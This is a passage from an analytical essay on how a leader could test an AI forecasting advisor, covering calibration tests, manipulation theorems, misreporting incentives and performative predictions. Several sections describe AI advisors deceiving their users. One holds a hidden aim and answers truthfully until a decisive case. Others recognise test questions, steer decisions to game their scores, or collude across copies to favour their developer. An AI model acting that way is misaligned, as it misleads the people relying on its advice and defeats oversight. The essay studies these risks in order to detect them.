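which is exactly where it stands today. (The 0.8 and 0.3 here are chances of success after the news. They match the earlier chances of a decline only because success and a decline both start at 60%.) The equality has to hold for any coherent forecaster. An advisor that expected to be at 70% next year would already have reason to say 70% now.

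A leader can check on the first day whether the advisor's forecasts are consistent. Suppose the advisor puts the probability at 60% now, and says it will be 80% if tests decline and still 60% if they don't. If the advisor also gives tests a 60% chance of declining, its expected future probability is 72%, which is inconsistent with its current 60%. It would raise its forecast after good news but not lower it after bad news.

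The condition applies to averages, so a probability can legitimately keep moving in one direction. If the strait has a small chance of closing each month, the forecast probability that it stays open should rise a little after each month without a closure. A rare closure would cause one large fall, which balances the small rises on average.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the condition into a statistical test. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For one change from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

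$$(p'-p)^2-\left[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\right]=(2p-1)(p-p').$$

Without predictable drift, *p*′ equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. In the sanctions case, the fall from 60% to 30% produces movement of 0.09 but reduces uncertainty by only 0.03, an excess of 0.06. A rise to 80% would have produced movement of 0.04 and reduced uncertainty by 0.08, a shortfall of 0.04. The fall had a 40% chance and the rise a 60% chance, so the excess and the shortfall cancel on average.

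Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence, while too little suggests underreaction, or reading new evidence as support for an existing view. The equality holds between any two dates, so the leader can apply the test to forecasts of the final outcome years before it arrives. Augenblick and Rabin analysed 3,408 people's forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The excess was 32% when they left out the final outcomes. Excess movement was also a fairly stable trait, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two halves of a year among people who made an above-average number of forecasts. Algorithms can fail the test too, as when a baseball website's running estimates of which team would win moved about 7% too little.

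The test detects a fault that calibration misses. A forecaster who bases each forecast only on the latest piece of news can be perfectly calibrated at every horizon, yet their forecasts will swing back and forth without settling.

One strategy won't provide enough data, however. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates coherently has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which would take 52 swings of 20 points. A single series can never be rejected for moving too little, because of cases like the strait. They recommend pooling series until total movement reaches at least 3, which is what a dozen questions starting at 50% produce on average by the time they resolve. Modest faults take more data to detect. In their simulations, their test detected a forecaster who gave each piece of news 20% too much weight only about 10% of the time with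 ten series, and 62% of the time with 100. An AI advisor can at least update hundreds of long-range forecasts every week, which few human experts would agree to do.

Passing the test before the final outcome is weak evidence of good judgement. If the sanctions advisor ignored the missile tests and stayed at 60%, it would pass because its movement and its fall in uncertainty would both be zero. An advisor with a coherent but mistaken model of the country would pass too. The test also can't detect any error in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero.

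Opposite errors can also cancel out. In experiments and in betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A ten-year strategy produces a lot of weak evidence and occasional strong evidence, so an advisor that makes both errors might look fine on average. Testing its responses to weak and strong evidence separately would help reveal them.

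### From one-year skill to ten-year skill

The other inference is from the advisor's record to its skill at longer horizons. How much skill carries over depends on *r*, the correlation between short-range and long-range skill across a group of advisors. If the relationship is roughly linear, an advisor two standard deviations above the group's mean at short range should be, on average, 2*r* standard deviations above the mean at long range.

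With *r* = 0.7, that is 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a typical such advisor ahead of about 92% of its peers. With *r* = 0.1, it is 0.2 standard deviations, ahead of about 58%. If both kinds of skill are normally distributed, the chance that an advisor this good at short range is above average at long range is about 97% in the first case and 58% in the second. With *r* = 0.1, then, the leader has learned very little about long-range skill from two years of scoring.

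Those figures assume that the leader knows the advisor's true short-range skill, but measured scores also include luck. In the Good Judgment data, scores on two comparable sets of questions had a correlation of 0.74. At that correlation, a measured lead of two standard deviations corresponds to a true lead of about 1.7, and the expected long-range lead at *r* = 0.7 drops from 1.4 to 1.2.

A high *r* also doesn't measure how good the best long-range forecasters are. If every advisor's ten-year forecasts are barely better than a simple baseline, being well above average is worth little. And *r* depends on which advisors are compared. It could be high across a mix of weak and strong AI models simply because the strong ones are better at everything, but much lower among the few top models a leader would consider.

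Few forecasters have scored records at both horizons, so an estimate of *r* has to rest largely on reasoning about causes. *r* should be high when the same causes drive events at both horizons and conditions stay stable. For example, the number of pensioners next year and the number in ten years both depend on the current age structure and death rates, so someone who understands these will forecast both well. Habits such as starting from base rates and avoiding overconfidence should also help at any horizon, so *r* is unlikely to be zero.

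The sanctions case looks less favourable. The one-year forecasts depended on smuggling routes, oil prices and shipping. Whether the programme ends within ten years may depend on who succeeds the current ruler and how much that person fears an invasion. An advisor could understand smuggling, oil prices and shipping perfectly and have no insight into the succession. A change of government could also make eight years of accurate forecasts about the old one irrelevant.

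### The proposal to calibrate climate projections with seasonal forecasts

Climate scientists have argued over a similar inference in a field where they can write down the equations. They can't yet score a projection for 2100, but the same kind of computer model can forecast next season. In *Toward seamless prediction* (2008), Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues proposed using the reliability, or calibration, of seasonal forecasts to adjust the probabilities in climate projections. For example, if a model gave each of many winters an 80% chance of being wet and only 60% of them were, scientists would move its 80% projections for later in the century towards 60%.

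The argument is that clouds and other influences on how the Earth absorbs and loses heat affect next season as well as the next century, so a model that gets them wrong should make errors that show up early. Palmer and Weisheimer later defended the idea in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*, using a toy system in which a complex version stood for reality and a simplified version for the model. The simplified version responded very inaccurately to an outside push, and its short-range forecasts revealed the problem. This proves that short-range forecasts can reveal such a problem, but not that they will do so for real climate models.

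Christensen and Berner (2019), in *From reliable weather forecasts to skilful climate response*, objected that nobody had offered a rigorous theory linking short-range reliability to accurate projections, and set out to supply one. They found that predicting the long-run response to a small, steady push depends on getting the slowest patterns of variation right. Short forecasts can miss an error in these patterns. Suppose a disturbance fades with a time constant of 10 years in a model but 20 years in reality. After three months, about 97.5% of it remains in the model and 98.8% in reality, a difference that noise could easily hide. But the total response to a steady push is proportional to the time constant, so the model's long-run response is half the true one.

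Seasonal forecasts are therefore more informative than daily weather forecasts, because slow patterns have more influence on them. But Christensen and Berner point out that reliable seasonal forecasts also require getting fast patterns right, so a model can fail at seasonal forecasting and still give a correct climate projection. This undercuts the claim by Palmer and others that a model must be reliable at short range to give a skilful projection.

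A related problem arises when the cause that matters later has barely begun to operate. *Reply to RC4* (2020) includes a referee's summary of a study that adjusted climate projections using observations from a past period. The adjustment worked much better for temperature than for rainfall. The researchers attributed the difference to climate change having had no clear effect on rainfall during that period.

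For the sanctions, the slow patterns might be the share of the budget that goes to missiles, the number of engineers in training, or which faction controls the army. Forecasts about these should be better evidence of an advisor's ten-year judgement than forecasts about tanker traffic. But these patterns usually change so little in a year that an advisor can score well just by predicting no change.

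## Good scores earned without long-range knowledge

Predicting no change is only one way for an advisor to score well while knowing little. Economists and statisticians have studied the extreme case of an expert who knows nothing about the subject but knows exactly how the examiner will score the forecasts.

Suppose a leader checks only that the average forecast matches the share of events that happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how an expert can pass without reading the questions. The expert says 100% when past forecasts have averaged too low, 0% when they have averaged too high, and 50% when the average is right. The errors offset each other, so the difference between the average forecast and the actual share shrinks towards zero as questions accumulate.

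A calibration check compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each stated probability. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass this check too, on any sequence of events, by choosing some forecasts at random. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who could predict each forecast could make the event happen exactly when the forecast was below 50%, so every forecast would miss by at least 50 points.

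### How an ignorant forecaster becomes calibrated

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, prove a slightly weaker version by imagining a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the events. If Nature had to announce its odds in advance, the forecaster could repeat them, rounded to the nearest permitted number, and would be well calibrated over a long run. By the minimax theorem, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, whatever a player can guarantee after hearing the opponent's random strategy, they can also guarantee by randomising without hearing it. So some randomised forecasting method stays calibrated whatever Nature does.

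That argument shows that a method exists but doesn't describe one. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives one simple enough to run by hand. Suppose an advisor forecasts in steps of ten points. It has said 60% ten times, and eight of those events happened, two more than 60% implies. It has also said 70% ten times, and five happened, two fewer than 70% implies. For the next question, whatever it is about, the advisor tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70%.

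| Coin toss | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Says 60% | Excess grows from 2 to 2.4 | Excess shrinks from 2 to 1.4 |
| Says 70% | Shortfall shrinks from 2 to 1.7 | Shortfall grows from 2 to 2.7 |

Either way, one answer reduces an old error and the other increases one by nearly the same amount, so on average the record hardly gets worse. When the gaps are unequal, the advisor picks the number with the smaller gap more often. Over a long run, a slight variant of this method keeps the average calibration error to half the spacing between permitted forecasts, or five points here. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the advisor is only correcting its past record.

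The method works only if the advisor learns each outcome before making the next forecast, so a leader can block it by collecting every forecast on the first day. But then a single shock that settles many questions at once can make an honest advisor look badly calibrated.

### Harder tests

An obvious response is to look for patterns that a calibration check misses. Suppose the weather repeatedly runs dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately, even though two dry days are always followed by a wet one. A leader could add a check for that pattern, and then for others.

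Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that extra checks don't solve the problem. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of events and is unlikely to fail an expert who states the true probabilities, whatever those are, then an ignorant expert who knows the test can pass it with high probability on any sequence of events. The minimax argument applies again, because an expert told the true probabilities could pass by repeating them. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can run indefinitely, provided that the tests use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made.

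In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni did construct a test that an ignorant expert can't be sure of passing. The expert has to state at the start what they would forecast after every possible history. Few human experts could do that, but a developer can come much closer by freezing a copy of an AI advisor. The leader could later ask the copy what it would have forecast if missile tests had declined. However, the test is a mathematical construction on infinite sequences, and even the versions that can fail an expert in finite time may take extremely long to do so.

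### What the replies restore

Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, asked how much computing power an ignorant expert would need to pass a test. In one of their tests, the events encode a number followed by a list of its prime factors. If the list is correct, the test fails any expert who gave it a very low probability. Someone who knows the true odds will rarely fail. An ignorant expert who could pass on every sequence would need to be able to factor large numbers, and many cryptographic systems are secure only if nobody can do that quickly.

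Some tests can still expose an uninformed expert who has realistic computing power. A calibration check can't, because an expert can pass it by randomising forecasts, which takes almost no computing. Foster and Vohra also suggest being sceptical when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself, and most checks that a leader could run on an AI advisor are that simple.

Another reply is to test experts against each other. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true odds, a simple comparison of their records can identify that expert, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks whether each expert is calibrated given what the others said. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster always says 50% while the other correctly alternates between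 100% and 0%. Both are calibrated when tested separately. But it always rains on the days when the second says 100%, so the first forecaster's 50% is miscalibrated on those days.

Comparing two experts makes it possible again to identify an informed one, if there is one. Foster and Vohra report that if neither knows the truth, both can still produce false forecasts that pass however events turn out. Two AI advisors trained on much the same text could easily both lack knowledge of who will succeed the sanctioned country's ruler.

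A leader's most useful response is to stop treating calibration as a sign of expertise. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend the Brier score instead, because it also rewards discrimination, which takes knowledge. The leader can calibrate the forecasts without the advisor's help, by replacing each one with the frequency of events on earlier occasions when the advisor gave that same number. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this improves the Brier score by as much as perfect calibration would have.

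A Brier or log score still needs a baseline, and even a fixed baseline can be gamed if any lead over it counts as a pass. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example that is easy to work out for ten yes-or-no events. Suppose the baseline treats all 1,024 possible sequences of results as equally likely. An expert who knows nothing about the events picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the rest. Unless that sequence occurs, the expert has given the actual results a higher probability than the baseline did, and so passes 99.9% of the time.

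However, the winning margin in that example is only about 0.1%. The leader could instead require the advisor to have given the actual results at least 20 times the probability that the baseline gave them. If the baseline's odds are correct, the expected value of that ratio can't exceed 1, so no forecaster has more than a 5% chance of reaching 20. On the log score, the requirement is a total lead of about 3.0. The sanctions advisor gave its four results a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 20%, while saying 75% every time gave them about 10.5%, so the ratio is only 1.9.

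This restores a real test, but the test will fail a true expert whose odds are close to the baseline's. Pomatto proves that this drawback is unavoidable. A test can separate informed from ignorant experts only if the examiner rules out enough theories in advance that some weighted average of the rest differs clearly from each of them. That average serves as the baseline. Most leaders should be happy to accept the drawback, because an advisor that barely differs from the baseline gives them little information beyond it.

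### Advisors that choose their own questions

All of these theorems assume that Nature supplies the events. An advisor that proposes its own interim forecasts can earn a good score much more easily, without misstating any probabilities.

A list of 100 possible questions about the sanctions might have fifty on oil and shipping, which the advisor understands well, and fifty on what the government will do about its missiles, which the advisor knows nothing about. On oil and shipping, it gives each event a probability of 90% or 10%, and these probabilities are accurate, so its expected Brier score is 0.09. On missiles, it says 50% each time and scores 0.25. If the advisor picks forty questions, it can choose only oil and shipping questions and expect 0.09, but if the leader draws forty at random from the whole list, the expected score is 0.17. Scoring the two subjects separately is better still,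 because it exposes the 0.25 on missiles.

Even when scored against a baseline, an advisor can earn a good score without long-range knowledge. The baseline removes the credit for trivial questions, such as whether the country will still exist next year, but the advisor still gets credit for real skill at forecasting oil and shipping.

An advisor can also score well by understating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose it fills its list with ten unrelated disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening, and forecasts 0% for all of them. There is an 82% chance that none happens, and then it gets a perfect score and beats an honest rival who said 2%. Foster and Vohra describe the same problem in finance, where fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss.

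To fix this, someone other than the advisor should write the questions before seeing any forecasts and require an answer to every one. Neither the advisor's developer nor a copy of the advisor should write them, since the copy probably has the same gaps in its knowledge. The questions should cover the parts of the plan that the final outcome depends on, even where good questions are hard to write. The advisor can still suggest milestones for judging the strategy, as long as the leader leaves them out of the advisor's record.

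Independent questions can't cover everything, though. Nobody can write a question about the ruler's successor in year eight that resolves in year two.

### Advisors that wait for the decisive case

So far, the advisor's only aim has been a good score. An advisor with other aims may also forecast accurately for years, because it needs the leader's trust.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. Advisers can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An adviser with opposed interests has a reason to do the same until they can gain more by exploiting their reputation.

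Whether a hostile adviser lies early depends on the stakes. For example, a leader thinks there is a 90% chance that her adviser shares her goals and a 10% chance that he is working against her. He will answer 100 minor questions and then a decisive one. A hostile adviser gains 1 from misleading her on each minor question and 1,000 from misleading her on the decisive one, but she will stop listening once she catches him lying. Lying early would gain him 1 and lose him 1,000, so he answers the 100 minor questions truthfully and then lies on the decisive one.

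After 100 true answers, the leader should still put the chance that her adviser shares her goals at 90%, because friendly and hostile advisers were equally certain to produce that record. A careless hostile adviser who lied one time in ten would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of giving 100 true answers in a row. If 30% of hostile advisers lost patience and lied before the hundredth answer, the clean record would raise her estimate only to about 93%. Starting with small decisions and gradually raising the stakes has the same weakness, because it removes only the hostile advisers who can't wait.

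This applies to an AI advisor only if the advisor has an aim that conflicts with the leader's in the decisive case. It could have acquired that aim by accident in training, or the aim could be its developer's. For example, a model might be accurate about everything except how to regulate the company that made it. The advisor doesn't need to remember its past answers or plan years ahead. Each copy only has to follow the same rule of answering honestly except when it recognises that the stakes are high and discovery is unlikely to come in time.

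Evaluators reported in 2026 that AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and say so in their written reasoning. This doesn't prove that a model would forecast differently outside a test, and much of the evidence comes from tests of conduct, such as whether a model will break rules, rather than forecasting. But interim forecasts are unusually easy to recognise as tests. Unlike "Should we renew the sanctions?", a question with a deadline, a numerical threshold and a named data source is obviously meant to be scored.

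### Questioning many copies

AI advisors are arguably easier to test for hidden motives than human ones. A human advisor meets one decisive case, remembers every earlier conversation, and would notice if the leader staged the same crisis 300 times. A leader with access to a fixed AI model can put the question to fresh copies that remember nothing, changing the country, the names and how important the decision seems. If the model misleads in 1% of cases that look decisive, there is a 95% chance that it will mislead at least once in 300 such cases.

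Staged cases also change the incentives in Sobel's model. Suppose only one in 1,000 questions that look decisive is real, and the leader already knows the right answer to the rest. A copy that lies on one of these questions will almost certainly expose the whole AI model. Lying is worthwhile only if the gain from a successful lie is more than 999 times the loss from exposure.

This depends on the disguises being convincing. A model that can pick out the one real question will behave perfectly on the other 999, and the leader will become more confident for no good reason. It also depends on noticing the lie, which is difficult when the right answer is a probability for an event ten years away. The leader can then look for inconsistencies that can be detected before the outcome is known. One copy could advise on regulating the model's own developer, and another on regulating an invented company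 with the same products and market share. If the recommended rules differ, the leader has immediate evidence of favouritism. Proposed trials with deliberately misleading advisors would help measure how often such methods work.

Repeated questioning is much less useful for catching an honest mistake. If the model wrongly believes that the ruler's successor will give up the missiles, every copy is likely to repeat the error, however the leader disguises the question.

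## Forecasts that depend on what the leader decides

Most strategic advice consists of conditional forecasts, one for each option, such as the sanctions advisor's forecasts of 60% with sanctions and 25% without. Only the forecast for the option the leader chooses can be checked against what happens.

This gap is serious because the case for sanctions rests on the 35-point difference between the two numbers. If the true chance without sanctions were 55%, a decade of hardship would raise the chance by only five points, and scoring would not reveal the mistake. The gap also hides underestimates more than overestimates, because a leader tends to choose an option the advisor overrates and then discovers the error, but rejects a good option the advisor underrates, so that error is never recorded.

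### Why a lie about a rejected option pays

Suppose option A would succeed with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1. The leader picks the option the advisor says is more likely to succeed, then rewards the advisor according to its Brier score on that option. For an AI system, the reward might be a training signal or continued use.

| Advisor's report | Leader picks | Expected Brier score | Chance of success |
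|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% | A | 0.24 | 60% |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The lie about A is never scored, and the forecast for B is exactly right, so the dishonest advisor gets the better record. Normally a forecaster can improve its expected score only by reducing its own error. Here the advisor can also improve it by steering the leader towards an option whose outcome is inherently less random, and an option that is certain to fail is ideal for this purpose.

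The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm described this incentive in 2010. It also exists when the options are closer together than A and B. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example in which the better option has a 50% chance and the worse one 25%. Lying improves the expected score from 0.25 to about 0.19.

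Scoring against a baseline changes which option the advisor prefers, but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two developers, here called Ann and Ben. Existing forecasts give Ann a 60% chance of finishing on time and Ben 80%. An expert who is paid for improving on those forecasts believes the chances are 70% and 80%. Reporting honestly gets Ben hired and earns the expert nothing, because the expert agrees with the existing forecast for Ben. If the expert reports 70% for Ann but only 50% for Ben, the manager hires Ann, and the expert expects to be paid for a Brier improvement of 0.01.

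How often AI advisors would behave like this is an open question. Training a model only on past events doesn't reward steering, since its forecasts can't change what happened. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways the behaviour could still arise, including a model that searches for the forecast with the best expected score, and selection among competing models. Selection can produce the behaviour without any intent to steer. If a leader tries several advisors and keeps the one with the best record, an advisor that happens to be too pessimistic about unpredictable options has an advantage.

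### Choosing at random

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the leader always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule of the usual kind, which treats success and failure alike, can guarantee that the leader chooses the option that is actually best.

Chen and colleagues studied leaders who are willing to choose partly at random. They proved that a rule can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Two advisors who disagree only about an option that will never be chosen would expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer its own honest answer.

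If every option has some chance of being chosen, the leader can divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the leader takes the option with the best forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. A score on the unlikely option is then multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets how rarely that option is chosen. The honest advisor's expected penalty is 0.24 for A plus 0.09 for B, or 0.33, whichever option the leader favours. Forecasting 5% for A raises the expected penalty on A to about 0.54 and the total to 0.63, so lying no longer improves the advisor's score.

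The leader seems to lose little in this case, since the chance of success falls only from 60% to 57.5%. But a leader who takes the disfavoured option once in 1,000 decisions has to multiply the score of its forecast by 1,000, and Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the probability of taking that option approaches zero. Even a leader who takes disfavoured options 5% of the time would need about 6,800 decisions to collect 340 scored forecasts of them, the number given earlier for detecting a ten-point error.

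States rarely make that many similar decisions, and they can hardly randomise the largest ones. No government could tell its citizens that it had gone to war because of a lottery. Even a leader who promised to obey the draw would be tempted to ignore it if it picked a disastrous option, and an advisor that expected this would have its old incentive back. The weighting also requires the exact probability of choosing each option, which Hudson notes people may not know. Randomising is more realistic for smaller measures, such as assigning a pilot programme to some districts by lot.

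A lottery, where possible, also separates a conditional forecast from a causal one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of choosing a Democratic presidential nominee. An AI forecaster might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%, reasoning that the party would nominate a socialist mainly in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given situation. Likewise, if leaders tend to impose sanctions on governments that are already weakening, success will be more likely with sanctions than without, even if the sanctions do nothing. A lottery removes the link between a government's weakness and the decision to sanction it. FutureSearch has added a feature for asking explicitly causal questions, but without a lottery there is no sure way to grade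 the answers.

### Paying the advisor with a share of the outcome

The alternative is to reward the advisor more for success than for failure. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer do this by having the leader give or sell the advisor shares in the project, so that the advisor gains when the leader does.

For example, a share might pay 1 if the strategy succeeds, with a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the advisor buys up to one share. An advisor recommending A should keep buying until the price reaches 0.6, the expected value of a share. It then owns 0.6 of a share, for which it paid 0.18, and expects to get back 0.36. Its expected profit is 0.18, compared with 0.005 if it recommends B, so it prefers A. The leader can also tell from where the advisor stops buying that it believes A has a 60% chance of success.

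The leader can avoid randomising, but then learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a rule secures an honest recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value to the leader, not about the probability of any particular result. If the rule also rewarded accuracy on other details, the advisor would have a reason to recommend options whose details are easy to predict. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) also found in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a leader who asks a single expert for a recommendation, instead of forecasts for every option, doesn't need to randomise.

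An advisor scored on the milestones of whichever plan the leader adopts has a reason to recommend plans with predictable milestones. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy is safe if it is worth less than the smallest difference in expected value between any two options. If two options have success chances of 60% and 58%, the bonus must be worth less than a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of success. The leader would also need to know the smallest difference in advance.

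Shares also have practical problems. They reward the advisor only when the final outcome is known, which for the sanctions is ten years away. Hudson points out that the leader also has to put a value on every possible outcome, which is very difficult. And a share won't outweigh a larger stake elsewhere, such as a developer's interest in how the leader regulates it. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes rules that make such experts honest. According to Chen and colleagues, the rules compensate the expert for whatever it loses from the decision, and the model assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast. A leader might reasonably look for a different advisor rather than compensate a technology company for every unwelcome regulation.

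### Forecasts that change the event

So far, the forecast has affected events only by influencing which option the leader picks. More generally, forecasts that influence the outcomes they describe are called performative predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it.

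The sanctions example could easily produce a self-fulfilling forecast. Neither neighbour wants to be the only one to join, so a published forecast that both will join makes each more willing. Suppose the chance that both join is 30% plus half the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is then 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. But if the advisor forecasts 100%, the chance rises to 80% and the expected score improves to 0.20, so the advisor scores better by overstating the chance by 20 points.

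A forecast about the strait could be self-defeating. Suppose the leader sends naval escorts if the advisor puts the chance of closure above 20%, and that the true chance is 30% without escorts and 5% with them. Every forecast above 20% is then too high and every forecast of 20% or less is too low, so no forecast can be accurate. The advisor's best whole-number answer is 21%, which is too high but leads the leader to send escorts.

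Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is exactly 70%, the hospital doesn't provide the care, and the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.13 (lower is better). If the forecast is any higher, the hospital provides the care, but the expected score is at least 0.41. The forecast with the best score therefore leaves these patients with a 90% risk of death.

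Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast has a better expected score. If the forecast's influence varies smoothly and otherwise at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, they proved that the best-scoring forecast misstates the chance by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. If moving the forecast by ten points moves the true chance by one point, the strength is 0.1, so the advisor never gains from misstating the chance by more than five points.

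For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the advisor's misstatement as small as the leader likes, as long as the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But the penalties become very uneven, so an error near 67% might lower the advisor's score vastly more than the same error near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful result for yes-or-no questions by adding audits to the model.

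Even a perfectly honest advisor can have too much influence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be accurate and have the same expected Brier score, but depositors would much prefer 10%. Developers can at least keep the score from influencing which fixed point the model reaches, by training it to match events while treating the world's reaction to its forecasts as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that the starting point of training determines which one.

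Conditional forecasts are another remedy. A forecast of "30% without escorts, 5% with them" is accurate whatever the leader does after reading it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this works only if the forecast affects the event solely through the conditions it names. This requirement isn't met if the foreign government also reads the forecast and changes its plans. And if the leader sends escorts, nobody can score the 30% forecast, as with any forecast about a rejected option.

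### Scoring two advisors against each other

Hudson proposes asking two or more advisors for conditional forecasts and rewarding each with its score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. An advisor then gains nothing by steering the leader towards a predictable option, because that improves every advisor's score equally.

Suppose the leader choosing between options A and B believes the more favourable of the two advisors' forecasts for each option. If one advisor gives A a 5% chance and the other says 60%, the leader still picks A, and the dishonest advisor expects to lose by 0.30. If both say 5%, the leader picks B and both score zero, but either could have expected to gain 0.30 by telling the truth. Overselling B also fails, because an advisor that gives it a 90% chance gets it chosen and then expects to lose by 0.64 to a rival that said 10%.

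When all the advisors know the true probabilities, Hudson proves that the leader picks the best option in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no advisor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The leader doesn't need to randomise or put a value on every outcome. Advisors still have only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected options. The leader can make that incentive strict by randomising among a few acceptable options, without risking a catastrophic one.

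Shared knowledge is a strong assumption because real advisors make honest mistakes, and a leader who always believes the more favourable forecast will tend to choose options that an advisor has overrated. Hudson shows that, with two advisors, averaging their forecasts also works, at least in theory. The experiments used simulated decisions with eight options and eight outcomes. Models trained without the competition learned to steer the decision, and the simulated decision maker's results levelled off earlier and at a lower level than when models were trained with it. The experiments show that the method can work when the incentive to steer is built in, but not how large the problem is for a real government.

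Competition also can't test an option that both advisors honestly underrate, and it doesn't remove outside interests. For example, two copies of a model that both favour their developer can tell the same lie without lowering their scores.

### Questions the leader cannot influence

A simpler approach is to score the advisor on events that neither the leader nor the forecast can affect, such as an election in a distant country. Every forecast can then be scored whichever option the leader picks, and the advisor cannot improve its score by influencing the decision. The world oil price might qualify, but only if the sanctioned country is a minor producer.

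Short horizons also help. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short-term forecasts because policy changes would have little time to affect the outcomes. The leader can also have an independent office seal some forecasts until they resolve, since a forecast nobody has read can't affect the outcome. Forecasts made after the leader has committed to the sanctions can't influence that decision, although they may influence whether the leader renews them.

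A leader who scores only forecasts of events they don't influence gives up evidence about how well the advisor predicts the effects of policy. Forecasts of foreign elections test how well the advisor understands the world, but they reveal little about whether it knows how a government reacts when its income collapses. Events that are further off and depend more on the leader's actions are more relevant to the strategy but harder to score unambiguously.

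A partial substitute is to ask about other governments' decisions. If another country has just imposed sanctions on a third, the advisor can forecast the sanctions' effects, and the leader will learn the answer without having influenced either government. This tests knowledge of how sanctions work, but only in cases where a government chose to use them, and governments may choose the cases where they already expect sanctions to work.

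## Tournaments that compare short-range accuracy with long-range views

Whichever events a leader scores, the record will cover a year or two of a ten-year strategy. People who disagree about the distant future have the same problem on a larger scale. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed a new kind of forecasting tournament for them, which would hold participants strictly accountable for short-term accuracy while they debated long-term dangers. The largest so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants estimated how likely nuclear war, disease, AI and other causes were to bring about a catastrophe (the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) or human extinction by 2100. They also made many forecasts that would resolve much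 sooner.

### Four months of argument

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate. Everyone then submitted individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

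Tournament organisers can't wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the organisers tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

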